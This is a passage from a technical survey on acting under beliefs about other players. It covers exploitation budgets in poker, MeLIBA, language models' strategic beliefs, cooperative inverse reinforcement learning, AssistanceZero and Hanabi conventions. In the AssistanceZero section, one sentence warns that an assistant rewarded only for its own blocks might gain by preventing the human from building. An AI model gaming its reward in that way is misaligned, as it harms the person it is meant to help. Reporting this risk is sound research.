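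$$\Delta(\varepsilon; \pi) = \max_{d(\theta, \theta^\star) \le \varepsilon} \Big( \max_{\phi} \text{Payoff}(\phi, \theta^\star) - \text{Payoff}(\pi(\theta), \theta^\star) \Big).$$

The missed opportunity is $\Delta(0; \pi)$, the shortfall when the belief is correct. The risk is the largest shortfall over all possible errors in the belief.

Matching pennies shows how missed opportunity and risk are connected. Both players choose heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 if they match and loses 1 if they don't. Choosing at random guarantees an average of 0. Against an opponent who always plays heads, the agent could have earned 1, so its missed opportunity and risk are both 1. Playing the best response to the belief misses nothing if the belief is right. If the belief is the reverse of the truth, the agent gets −1 instead of 1, a risk of 2. An agent that follows its belief with probability $\lambda$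 and otherwise chooses at random misses $1 - \lambda$ and risks $1 + \lambda$. Li and colleagues prove that no strategy does better in this game, so the agent can reduce its missed opportunity only by increasing its risk by the same amount.

For other one-shot games, the bounds on the same mixture depend on $\mu$, the largest payoff, $\nu$, a lower bound on the value of the game to the agent, and $\eta$, the greatest distance between two hypothesised types. The mixture misses at most $(1-\lambda)(\mu - \nu)$ and risks at most $(1-\lambda)(\mu-\nu) + \lambda\mu\eta$. A shorter list of similar types has a smaller $\eta$ and so a smaller bound on the risk, provided that the true type is on the list. Matching pennies has $\mu = 1$, $\nu = 0$ and $\eta = 2$, which gives the figures above.

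In stochastic Bayesian games, an action also affects later states, and simple mixing is harder to analyse. Li and colleagues instead let the agent maximise a weighted average of two values, one based on its beliefs about the other players' types and one that assumes the types most damaging to it. They construct a game in which any strategy that misses at most $(r_{\max} - \nu)(1-\lambda)/(1-\lambda\gamma)$ must risk at least $(r_{\max} - \nu)(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest one-step reward.

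Their upper bounds have the same form but include very large constants that depend on the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the constant is 411 for missed opportunity and over 100 for risk. The total payoffs of two strategies can never differ by more than $20\, r_{\max}$ at that discount factor, so the upper bound on risk excludes no possible value. The theorems show that a trade-off exists in games with states, but a designer can't yet use them to calculate how much risk a particular choice of $\lambda$ involves. In simulations of rangers protecting elephants from poachers, Li and colleagues found that the effect of trusting the belief varied with the type of poacher.

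A more recent method, presented in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026), calculates how much a strategy could lose before the agent plays it. The method applies to two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy guarantees a known average payoff against any opponent. The agent starts with that strategy and records how often the opponent takes each action. It treats a habit as real only when the confidence interval for an action's frequency clearly excludes the equilibrium frequency. It then computes a response to an opponent who follows the suspected habits part of the time and may do anything otherwise. Before playing this response, the agent calculates exactly how much a perfectly informed opponent could win against it, and discards the response if that amount exceeds a fixed budget. A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's winnings but cannot push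 its expected loss past the budget.

Li and Huang tested this in Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker, with 24 scripted opponents and a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. The agent gained 0.209 chips per hand over equilibrium play, and none of its strategies exceeded the budget. An agent that used the same model but alternated at random between a best response and equilibrium play gained 0.227, but an informed opponent could have won 2.04 chips per hand from it, almost 14 times the budget. Random mixing is the best possible compromise in matching pennies, but it was not the best here. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' lower bound, which concerns the worst game and allows better compromises in others.

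The agent still gave up most of the possible gain to stay safe. An agent that knew each opponent's strategy would have gained 1.169 chips per hand, more than five times as much. Small deviations spread over many decisions were especially hard to confirm. The agent acted on them against only 1 of 12 such opponents in 800 hands, and against 7 of 12 in 5,000.

The trust game is not zero-sum, but an agent can guarantee itself 0 by declining, so it could set a budget in the same way. If a stranger betrays at once, a trusting agent loses 2. To keep its worst expected loss to 0.1, the agent could follow its two-round plan only 5% of the time, which would earn it less than 0.004 if its model were right. Protecting itself against every conceivable partner would leave the agent almost nothing to gain from its belief. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) acknowledges a similar drawback in its own method for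 team games, which minimises the worst exploitability over all types and ignores how likely each type is. If the type that causes the most trouble is rare, the resulting strategy may be too cautious in ordinary play.

Partners who learn present a different difficulty, because the agent's present actions shape their later behaviour. Handina, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, study a partner whose average payoff approaches that of the best single action in hindsight. A natural target for the agent is the payoff it could earn by committing to a strategy to which the partner then responds. Against some learners, the number of rounds needed to find a nearly optimal commitment grows exponentially with the number of the agent's actions. With sufficiently accurate advice about the learner, it grows only polynomially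 in a large class of games. But an agent that uses a prediction of the learner's payoffs generally cannot guarantee itself both nearly the full value of commitment when the prediction is accurate and about the payoff of its own best fixed action when the prediction is inaccurate.

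## Learning the belief update with a neural network: MeLIBA

HBA needs a designer to write every likely type as a program, which is hard when partners vary continuously. Drivers at a junction, for example, differ in caution, reaction time and skill, and they respond to each other. The designer may still be able to supply examples from a simulator or recordings of real drivers. An agent can then practise with many sampled partners and learn how to recognise and respond to each one.

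Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, present a method of this kind called MeLIBA (Meta Learning Interactive Bayesian Agents). It addresses a problem known as interactive Bayesian reinforcement learning. The agent controls only its own policy $\pi_1$, while chance draws the other players' policies $\pi_{-1}$ from a prior $P$. The agent seeks

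$$\max_{\pi_1} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{-1} \sim P} \Big[ \mathbb{E} \Big[ \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1} \Big] \Big],$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in one game. Rewards count from the first step, while the agent is still finding out whom it has met. The other players' policies act as their types and, as in HBA, may depend on the whole history of the current game. The players' memories reset before the next one. The best policy solves the resulting belief MDP.

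### Exact planning over a family of behaviours

If a formula with a few unknown parameters describes the other player, the agent can compute its belief exactly. Hoang and Low (2013), in *A General Framework for Interacting Bayes-Optimally with Self-Interested Agents*, let $p(v \mid s, \lambda)$ be the probability that a player with parameters $\lambda$ takes action $v$ in state $s$. From a prior $b_0$, the belief becomes

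$$b(\lambda) \propto b_0(\lambda) \prod_{s,v} p(v \mid s, \lambda)^{n(s,v)},$$

where $n(s,v)$ counts how often the player has taken that action in that state. A table of counts is therefore enough to store a belief over infinitely many types. Because the same $\lambda$ governs every state, an observation in one state also improves predictions in the others.

Planning is much harder. The set of plans the agent has to compare is finite, but its size grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps left. Hoang and Low keep only the plans that are best for a sample of beliefs, and they approximate the value of each plan with a fixed set of functions. This reduces the computation to polynomial time.

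The method was tested with two vehicles approaching an intersection. One used the method, and the other followed a standard model of driving with four unknown parameters: acceleration, deceleration, reaction time and imperfection. The vehicle using the method performed significantly better than one that assumed average values for all four, and better than one using an earlier method that considered only the short-term value of information. The method still requires a correct formula for how people drive, which MeLIBA replaces with a network trained on examples.

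### How MeLIBA represents and trains the belief

MeLIBA describes each partner with two hidden variables. The first, $m$, represents characteristics that stay the same throughout the game, and the second, $m_t$, represents the partner's internal state at step $t$, which can change. For a partner who cooperates after three friendly moves in a row, $m$ could represent the threshold of three and $m_t$ the number of friendly moves in the current run.

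The system has three neural networks:

- The encoder takes the history of states, actions and rewards, and outputs the means $\mu_t$ and variances $\sigma_t$ of a Gaussian distribution $q_t$ over $m$ and $m_t$. This distribution is the approximate belief. The encoder is hierarchical: its earlier layers produce $m$ and its deeper layers produce $m_t$.
- The decoder takes values of $m$ and $m_t$ and predicts the partner's future actions. It is recurrent, meaning that it carries a memory from step to step, so its predictions can follow changes in the partner's internal state.
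- The policy takes the visible state together with $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$, and chooses the agent's action.

The encoder and decoder form a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress data into a few random variables and recover information from them. They train together to maximise

$$\text{ELBO}_t = \mathbb{E}_{q_t} \big[ \log p(\text{partner's future actions} \mid m, m_t) \big] - \text{KL}(q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1}).$$

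The first term is larger when the decoder's predictions are more accurate. The second subtracts the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new belief and the previous one, which measures how much the belief has changed. Maximizing the ELBO therefore favors a change in belief only if it improves prediction enough to outweigh the divergence. The previous belief serves as the prior, as in a Bayesian update, and at the first step it is a standard Gaussian. ELBO stands for "evidence lower bound", because the quantity can never exceed the log probability of the partner's actions. The resulting Gaussian is an approximation and is not guaranteed to match the true posterior.

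Training repeats these steps:

1. The program draws partners from the population and plays whole games with them, using the current encoder and policy.
2. For each step of a finished game, the encoder computes a belief from the history up to that point, and the decoder predicts the rest of the partner's actions. The program compares the predictions with what the partner did and adjusts both networks.
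3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. In the experiments, Zintgraf and colleagues did not let the reward alter the encoder, so the belief came from prediction alone.

During deployment the networks are fixed, and the agent doesn't need the decoder. After each step, the encoder updates $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$, and the policy uses them to choose the next action. Unlike HBA, the agent does no planning. It can still give up immediate reward to learn about its partner, because the policy was trained to maximize reward over whole games, including later gains from that information.

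*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers two Gaussian variables from each agent's history and, like MeLIBA, uses the previous posterior as the next prior.

### What the experiments found about explicit beliefs

The first experiment used the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 1. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 8. If neither swerves, each gets −1. The agent played 13 rounds against one of three scripted opponents, who swerved only after the agent had swerved once, twice or three times in a row.

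The best strategy is to keep swerving until the opponent swerves too, which reveals the opponent's type. From then on, the agent swerves just often enough to make the opponent swerve, then drives straight to earn 8 points. Over 13 rounds this earns 49, 33 or 25 points, depending on the opponent, which is as much as an agent that knew the type in advance could earn. The average is 35.7, compared with 28 for the best sequence of moves fixed beforehand.

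MeLIBA learned this strategy. Its lasting variable separated the three types within one or two rounds, and its changing variable counted how often the agent had swerved. Zintgraf and colleagues compared MeLIBA with several alternatives. RL², a recurrent policy that learns from reward alone and has to keep any information about the opponent in its memory, also learned the best strategy. MeLIBA-m, a version with only the lasting variable and a decoder without memory, failed to learn it because it could not represent an opponent who counts. LIOM, an earlier method with the same limitation, did worse still. Its policy receives one random sample from the belief, which doesn't show how uncertain the belief is.

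Versions of MeLIBA without the hierarchy, or with only the changing variable, also solved the game. Using two separate variables made the belief easier to interpret but did not improve play.

In the second experiment, a cooperative game called Treasure Hunt, two players on a 10 × 10 grid had 100 steps to collect coloured coins and take them to matching banks. A pickup scored 0.1 points, a correct delivery 1 and a wrong delivery −1. Two of the three scripted partners each preferred one colour, and the third alternated. The agent did best by working out which coins its partner wanted and collecting the others.

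| Method | What the policy knows about the partner | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| MeLIBA | Mean and variance of both variables | 10.1 |
| MeLIBA-m | Mean and variance of the lasting variable | 10.0 |
| LIOM | A random sample from the belief | 10.2 |
| RL² | Whatever its memory retains | 7.7 |
| Average policy | Nothing that lets it adapt | 1.3 |

The top three methods all learned to predict the partner's actions, and their results did not differ significantly. Prediction therefore helped a great deal, but giving the policy a measure of uncertainty did not help here. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that RL² struggled because the reward gives little information about the partner's type. A simple classifier could identify the type accurately from MeLIBA's variables, but only partly from RL²'s memory.

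These results support learning to predict partners more than any particular form of belief. They also come from small populations. A designer could have listed three scripted types for HBA, but the experiments did not include HBA with such a list as a comparison.

### Beliefs held in memory

In principle, a recurrent network or a transformer can learn the best policy without a separate belief. To be optimal, its actions must depend on the history in the same way as those of an agent that computes the posterior, so its memory must retain whatever parts of the belief affect its choices.

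Prediction gives a network a further reason to retain the belief. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), which studies a transformer trained on poker games, points out that the probability of the next observation is a weighted average over hidden states:

$$\Pr(o \mid h) = \sum_s b(s) \Pr(o \mid s).$$

This formula is linear in the belief $b$, so researchers can look for the belief with a linear probe, a simple model that predicts a quantity from a network's internal activations. The formula doesn't prove that the network stores the whole belief, and the argument for the probe assumes that the relevant likelihood ratio is already present in the activations.

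In practice, a network trained only for reward may not encode hidden information in its memory. *SkyNet* (2026) gives a planning network extra outputs that predict hidden features of a card game. Probes found a modest amount of information about the hidden cards in the resulting network and none in the original.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that memory can be enough when the population is varied. Agents played 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against opponents who chose their moves using five random probabilities: one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents received no label identifying the opponent. During a game, a trained agent inferred how its opponent played and moved towards a best response through in-context learning, in which the network's weights stay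 fixed and only the contents of its memory change.

### Partners from outside the population

As in the entry game, a policy that is optimal for one population may not be optimal for another. In Chicken, a new opponent might swerve in the second round, like the first scripted type, and then drive straight forever. An agent that keeps playing its best response to the first type will crash every other round and finish with −5 points, while swerving throughout would earn 1.

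MeLIBA's agent may get no warning that its belief is wrong, because the encoder returns a Gaussian for any history. HBA's product posterior at least becomes undefined when every listed type gives the opponent's action probability zero. Training does not determine what MeLIBA's networks should do after histories that never occurred during training, just as Bayes' rule does not determine off-path beliefs.

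A small change in the population can do only limited damage. Suppose a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible expected return against $P$, and that returns always lie in a range of width $R$. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between $P$ and the distribution of real partners, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The policy then falls short of the best return against the real partners by at most

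$$\varepsilon + 2\delta R.$$

In Chicken, $R$ is 117. If one opponent in ten comes from outside the population, the bound allows a loss of 23 points, which is most of the average score. MeLIBA also has no proven value of $\varepsilon$, since its training is not guaranteed to find the best policy. It is designed for near-optimal expected return against the training distribution. Experiments support this aim, but there is no claim that the players are in equilibrium.

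Even this bound fails if the partners change their behaviour in response to the agent's policy. Weis and colleagues took an agent trained only against the random opponents, froze its weights, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen agent, leading it to cooperate while taking the larger share of the reward. The new agent scored about 0.9 points a round with one training algorithm and about 1.25 with another, where mutual cooperation would have given each player 1. The frozen agent's ability to adapt made it exploitable, because the new agent could steer the adaptation.

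Weis and colleagues then included learning agents in the population. Each agent played half its games against random opponents and half against another learner, and both algorithms led to cooperation. When the researchers told the agents who their opponents were, or removed the random opponents, the agents ended up defecting. They argue that having to infer the opponent makes every agent open to extortion, and that when two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. The result was less reliable when they trained two extorting agents directly against each other, and with one algorithm some runs later collapsed into mutual defection.

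They also analysed what training converges to when agents learn to predict the games that their own policies produce. If the predictions become perfect, each policy is a best response to that agent's own model, and the model is correct about everything that happens in play, though it may be wrong about what would follow an action nobody takes. This condition is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, which requires best responses to the others' real strategies. For example, an agent can keep cooperating because it wrongly expects punishment for defecting, and it will never discover the error if it never defects.

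### Whether language models act on their beliefs

Language models are also sequence models that infer things about other players from context, but most of their training was not on games against a known population. A model may therefore encode useful information about an opponent without having learned to act on it.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for such a gap in three open-weight models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. They used linear probes to extract information about opponents from the models' activations, and also asked the models directly. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five tests. In repeated games with two actions, a best response to the probed belief would have earned a higher payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, it would have achieved 96.2% of the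 possible improvement.

Because the researchers trained the probes on the correct answers, this shows that the information was available, not that the models used it as a belief. Giving the models the probes' results did not consistently improve their payoffs. The probed beliefs also became less Bayesian over time. By the tenth round, the correlation between changes in these beliefs and the correct updates had fallen to less than half its initial value.

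Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, tested the beliefs stated by three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters in five small zero-sum games. Between 39% and 53% of the models' actions were best responses to their stated beliefs, compared with 36% to 38% for random actions. Where a model's action usually varied with the situation, two of the models beat chance by 17 and 19 percentage points, and the third fell 4 points below it. On average, the stated beliefs were further from the equilibrium posterior than the prior was. The researchers asked for the belief and the action in separate prompts, and only the belief prompt described the opponent as unexploitable, so the wording may explain some of the inconsistency between beliefs and actions.

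A model may also fail to use a belief it is given. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) gave agents explicit beliefs about the hidden roles in Werewolf, where villagers try to identify the werewolves among them. The agents' actions seldom matched these beliefs. Giving beliefs only to the werewolves helped the villagers more than giving them only to the villagers' side, so the change in results is poor evidence that the agents used the beliefs.

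More capable models are much more consistent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including Werewolf. The Werewolf questions included how likely a player was to be the werewolf, whether to vote that player out, and whether to accept a bet on it. They then tested whether a single number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of answers correctly, compared with 50% by chance. A single stated probability provided over 90% of that predictive power in the best models. Weaker models were less predictable. The gap in the smaller models is therefore not a fixed feature of language models, though the study covered only single decisions about existing transcripts, not actual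 play, and a consistent belief can still be wrong.

Training can narrow the gap in small models. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on visual puzzles, where the unknown was a fact about the world, not another player. Before each action, the model listed the answers it still considered possible. When the evidence was insufficient and the list still had several entries, the untrained models gave a final answer on 3% to 68% of turns. After the researchers trained the models by rewarding actions according to the exact posterior, which their simulator could compute, the rate fell to between 0.1% and 2.2%. Accuracy was on average 17.1 percentage points higher than for untrained models that didn't list their beliefs.

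The models' lists did not become consistently more accurate. In a separate test on one model, rewarding only the accuracy of the list did not improve performance on the training tasks and lowered accuracy on two new sets of tasks. The gain came from training the models to gather more evidence before answering. Applying the same method to a game would require a simulator built with knowledge of how each type of partner behaves, which is possible with scripted partners but not with people.

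## Partners who share a goal: assistance games and Hanabi

HBA and MeLIBA take the other players' behaviour as given. HBA gets it from a designer's list of types, and MeLIBA from a population of training partners. When all the players share one goal, a designer can choose everyone's strategy together. Every player then knows how the others would act given any private information they might hold, so the belief update is correct and the multiplayer game reduces exactly to a one-agent problem. This works only if the partners use the strategies the designer chose, which is hard to ensure when one of them is a person.

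The one-agent problem needs a new kind of action. A small game from *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023) shows why. Two players each choose heads or tails, the second without seeing the first's choice, and both earn 1 if they match. The bandit calculation earlier worked backwards from the last decision. Here the second player decides last and can expect $\max(p, 1-p)$ if the first player chooses heads with probability $p$. That value depends on the first player's strategy, which the backward calculation has not reached yet. Sokota and colleagues call this the backward dependence problem. It does not arise in chess, where a position has the same value however the players got there.

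### A coordinator who sees only public information

The solution comes from control theory. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, imagine a coordinator who sees only what all the players know in common. The coordinator announces a prescription for each player, a rule that gives one action for each piece of private information the player might hold. It announces a rule rather than a single action because the best action may depend on that private information. The player then takes the action that matches its own information. In the coin game, the coordinator announces "heads" for the first player. The second player hears this and knows that heads is worth 1 and tails 0.

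The players don't need a real coordinator, because the announcements depend only on public information. They can agree on a plan beforehand and each work out the announcements alone. Nayyar and colleagues prove that the two problems are equivalent, since every set of strategies for the players corresponds to a plan for the coordinator with the same expected cost, and vice versa. The coordinator is a single agent facing a hidden state, so its problem is a POMDP. Using the coordinator's belief as the state turns that POMDP into a fully observed process called the public belief MDP.

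In a simple version, one player $i$ acts at a time, the players' private information $\theta$ never changes, and everyone sees the actions and the physical state $s$. The public belief MDP then has the following parts.

- The state is the pair $(s, b)$, where $b$ is a probability distribution over $\theta$ given everything public, including past prescriptions.
- An action is a prescription $g$, which maps the acting player's information $\theta_i$ to an action.
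- The reward is the average $\sum_\theta b(\theta)\, R(s, g(\theta_i), \theta)$.
- For the transition, the players see action $a$ with probability $\Pr(a) = \sum_{\theta:\, g(\theta_i) = a} b(\theta)$. The new belief $b'_a$ gives probability $b(\theta)/\Pr(a)$ to every $\theta$ for which the prescription yields $a$, and zero to the rest. The physical state changes according to $T(s' \mid s, a)$.

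The Bellman equation has its usual form, with prescriptions in place of actions:

$$V(s,b) = \max_{g} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta) \Big[ R(s, g(\theta_i), \theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, g(\theta_i))\, V(s', b'_{g(\theta_i)}) \Big].$$

The new belief depends on the whole prescription, including what the player would have done if its private information had been different. For example, we can infer from a guard's silence that all is well only if the guard would have shouted at any sign of trouble.

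An optimal plan for the coordinator gives the players jointly optimal strategies in which each player needs only its own private information and the public belief. Nayyar and colleagues point out that improving one player's strategy at a time cannot establish this result, because the best reply to a partner who uses the full public history may have to use that history too.

Using a coordinator can also reduce the number of options to compare. Suppose two players each see a private bit and a shared bit, and each chooses between two actions. Each player has 16 strategies, so a direct search compares 256 pairs. The coordinator treats the two values of the shared bit separately and compares 16 pairs of prescriptions for each, or 32 in all.

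But the number of prescriptions grows exponentially with the amount of private information. A player with 2 actions and 3 types has $2^3 = 8$ prescriptions. With three players, each with eight private observations and four actions, Garrido-Merchán counts 65,536 prescriptions per player and about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ combinations for a single step. The general problem is in a complexity class so hard that there is almost certainly no efficient way to avoid this growth.

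Another of Garrido-Merchán's examples is small enough to solve completely. A victim is behind one of two doors, and two rescuers each get a private signal that is right 80% of the time. They score 10 if both enter the right door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and a penalty if they split up. Each rescuer has four prescriptions, so there are 16 pairs. When the penalty is 2, the best pair has both rescuers follow their signals, for an average score of 5.36. When it is 20, following the signals averages −0.4, and the rescuers do better to agree on a door in advance and ignore their signals.

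A jointly optimal plan is always an equilibrium, since any change that helped one player would help them all. But Garrido-Merchán shows that an equilibrium can fall short of the optimum by any amount. The argument also depends on the shared goal, because making prescriptions public changes the game when the players are opponents, as in poker.

### Assistance games

An assistance game is a cooperative game in which only one player has private information. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where only the human knows the parameter $\theta$. Chance draws $\theta$ from a prior that both players know. In Bayesian game terms, $\theta$ is the human's type. The robot is rewarded for doing what the human wants, so it has a reason to find out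 what that is, and the human has a reason to teach it.

Since $\theta$ is the only private information, the public belief is the robot's belief about $\theta$. The coordinator's POMDP has only $|S| \times |\Theta|$ hidden states, whereas in a general team problem the hidden state would also include each player's private history. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, plus $\theta$ for the human.

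In this example, two goals, A and B, are equally likely. The human acts first, choosing between a common action that yields 3 under either goal and a special action that yields 1 under A and 0 under B. The robot then picks a goal, which yields 4 if it is right. Both players receive all the payoffs. The human has four prescriptions, and the table gives the average payoffs when the robot knows which one the human is using.

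| Human's rule | From the human's action | From the robot's pick | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common for both goals | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Special for A, common for B | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Common for A, special for B | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Special for both goals | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The coordinator picks the second rule. When the goal is A, the human gives up 2 by taking the special action so that the robot is sure to pick correctly. Backward dependence also appears here. After a common action, the robot's pick is worth 2 under the first rule but 4 under the second, where the action reveals that the goal is B.

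Players who improve their strategies separately may never find this plan. Suppose the human always takes the common action and the robot always picks B. With goal A, the human earns 3 from the common action and would earn only 1 from the special one, so they have no reason to signal. The robot never sees the special action, so it can believe that both goals would still be equally likely after it, which makes picking B as good as picking A. These strategies and beliefs form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium worth 5. The third rule also belongs to an equilibrium, worth 5.5, in which the special action means B.

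Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard way to infer a person's goals from behaviour, usually assumes that the person acts as an expert would alone. In the example, an expert alone always takes the common action, so the robot learns nothing from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that expert behaviour can be suboptimal even when the robot expects the person to behave that way. In their illustration, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ anywhere between 0 and 1. An expert alone makes one of each only if $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. But if the robot responds to one of each by making 50 of each, the total value is 1 + 50 = 51, compared with $92(1-\theta)$ for staples only and $92\theta$ for paperclips only. The person should therefore make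 one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. At $\theta = 0.49$, doing so lowers the value of the person's own items by 0.02 and raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

At each step the coordinator of an assistance game still has $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\,|A^R|$ actions to compare. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes the exponential factor without losing optimality. The method works because the human knows the state and the goal. Once the algorithm fixes a plan for how the robot will respond, it can calculate the human's best action for each goal directly. For example, suppose the robot plans to pick A after the special action and B after the common one. With goal A, the special action brings 1 + 4 = 5 and the common one 3. With goal B, the special action brings 0 and the common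 one 7. The human's best rule is therefore to take the special action for goal A and the common one for goal B, and the algorithm never has to try the other three rules.

The same calculation can allow for human error. In one common model, the human takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's value and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With $\beta = 1$, the human in the example signals goal A 88% of the time and the average total is 5.88. The human still has to know how the robot will interpret the special action.

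If the human ignores the convention and always takes the common action, the total falls to 5. The robot picks B every time, so it is wrong whenever the goal is A. It does no worse on average than an uninformed guess, but it is certain of its answer. If it could ask about the goal for a deduction of 1, asking would bring the total to 3 + 4 − 1 = 6, but a robot that is certain expects no benefit from asking. If the human instead uses the special action to mean B, the robot always picks the wrong goal and the average total drops to 1.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that programming both players to follow one plan is "clearly infeasible in reality".

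### An assistant trained against a model of people

A designer can avoid this assumption by giving up on the joint optimum. If a fixed model predicts how people act given each goal, the assistant's problem is an ordinary POMDP, and solving it gives a best response to the model. For a long time researchers could do this only for toy problems. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled it up to a version of Minecraft in which the assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. There are over $10^{400}$ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect change.

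PPO, the algorithm that trained MeLIBA's policy, failed here. An untrained assistant mostly places blocks incorrectly, and the shared reward also varies with the human's actions, so early in training the assistant mainly learns to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from building.

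AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. A recurrent network reads the history and produces four outputs:

- a probability for each of the assistant's actions;
- an estimate of future reward;
- a belief about the plan, in the form of a probability for each type of block at each location;
- a prediction of the human's next action.

The assistant chooses its actions by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The search uses the network's last two outputs as estimates of what the human will do and how much reward each move will bring. During training, the network learns to predict the true plan and the human's actions, and to imitate the search's choices.

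In tests on new houses, a simulated human working alone completed 70.8% of the house with 200 building actions. An assistant trained with recurrent PPO built none of the house, and the best PPO variant built about 7%. With AssistanceZero, the human and assistant together completed 79.8%, with the assistant building 27% of the house and the human needing only 158 actions. Switching the search off after training made no difference, so the advantage came from what the network had learned.

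The choice of human model also mattered. Models that maximised reward built much faster than people do and predicted people's actions badly. Models trained to imitate recordings of five people predicted actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The best compromise was a method called piKL, which uses search but favours actions that are likely under the imitation model.

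Laidlaw and colleagues then tested AssistanceZero with people, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation. People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When the assistant built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it removed the rest of the top row. It had learned to treat a correction as evidence about the plan, without any prior agreement on this convention.

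### Inventing conventions in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, every player has private information, and designers who control all the players can look for the best joint strategy. The players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's cards except their own. They try together to play the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited supply of tokens to give a hint. A hint identifies all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank. Three wrong plays end the game. Because hints are scarce, good players use them to convey more than their literal meaning.

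In Hanabi, two players can hold $6.2 \times 10^{13}$ combinations of hands at the start, too many to compute an exact public belief. A prescription would also have to specify an action for every hand the partner might hold. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduces the Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD), which approximates both the belief and the prescription.

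1. BAD stores a separate probability distribution for each card position, as if the cards were independent. This is not quite right, because a card in one hand cannot be in another, so a further calculation adjusts the distributions to fit each other better.
2. A neural network takes the public belief and one possible private observation, and gives a probability for each action. The players share a random seed, which turns these probabilities into a single definite prescription that all of them can compute.
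3. After an action, the algorithm samples thousands of hands from the current belief and checks in which of them the prescription would have produced that action. It raises the probability of cards that appear often in those hands.

Players must try different actions to learn, but a partner can infer little from an action chosen at random. With the shared seed, both players know which prescription they are trying out, so the partner can still interpret the action correctly.

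BAD averaged 24.17 points in two-player games and got a perfect score in 58.6% of them. The best earlier learning methods scored about 9 points less, and the best hand-written program scored 23.37. But Foerster and colleagues also trained a recurrent network that received a belief based only on hints and card counts, and it scored 23.92. The full Bayesian update added only about a quarter of a point to that average, but it raised the share of perfect games from 47.5% to 58.6%.

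The players had invented conventions, such as using a hint of "red" or "yellow" to tell the partner to play their newest card, which the partner did more than 80% of the time. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the information in BAD's beliefs came from such conventions, and the rest from the literal content of hints and from counting cards. SPARTA, a later method that adds search during play, raised the average score to 24.61. Some shuffles make a perfect score of 25 impossible, so there was little left to gain in games between copies of the same agent.

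### Partners who do not know the convention

A code in which red and yellow hints mean "play your newest card" is no better than one that uses blue and white hints, so separate training runs may settle on different codes. Agents from the same run then achieve excellent scores together but misread partners from other runs.

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built artificial partners that imitate human players, in order to measure how well agents work with people. They trained these partners on more than 100,000 two-player games from a website whose users follow a published set of conventions, then improved them with reinforcement learning that kept their play close to that of humans. The table shows average scores in two-player games, where three wrong plays reduce the score to zero.

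| Agent | Average with human-like partners |
|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 |
| Best response to an imitation of 1,858 human games | 19.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 |
| The human-like partners with each other | 22.76 |

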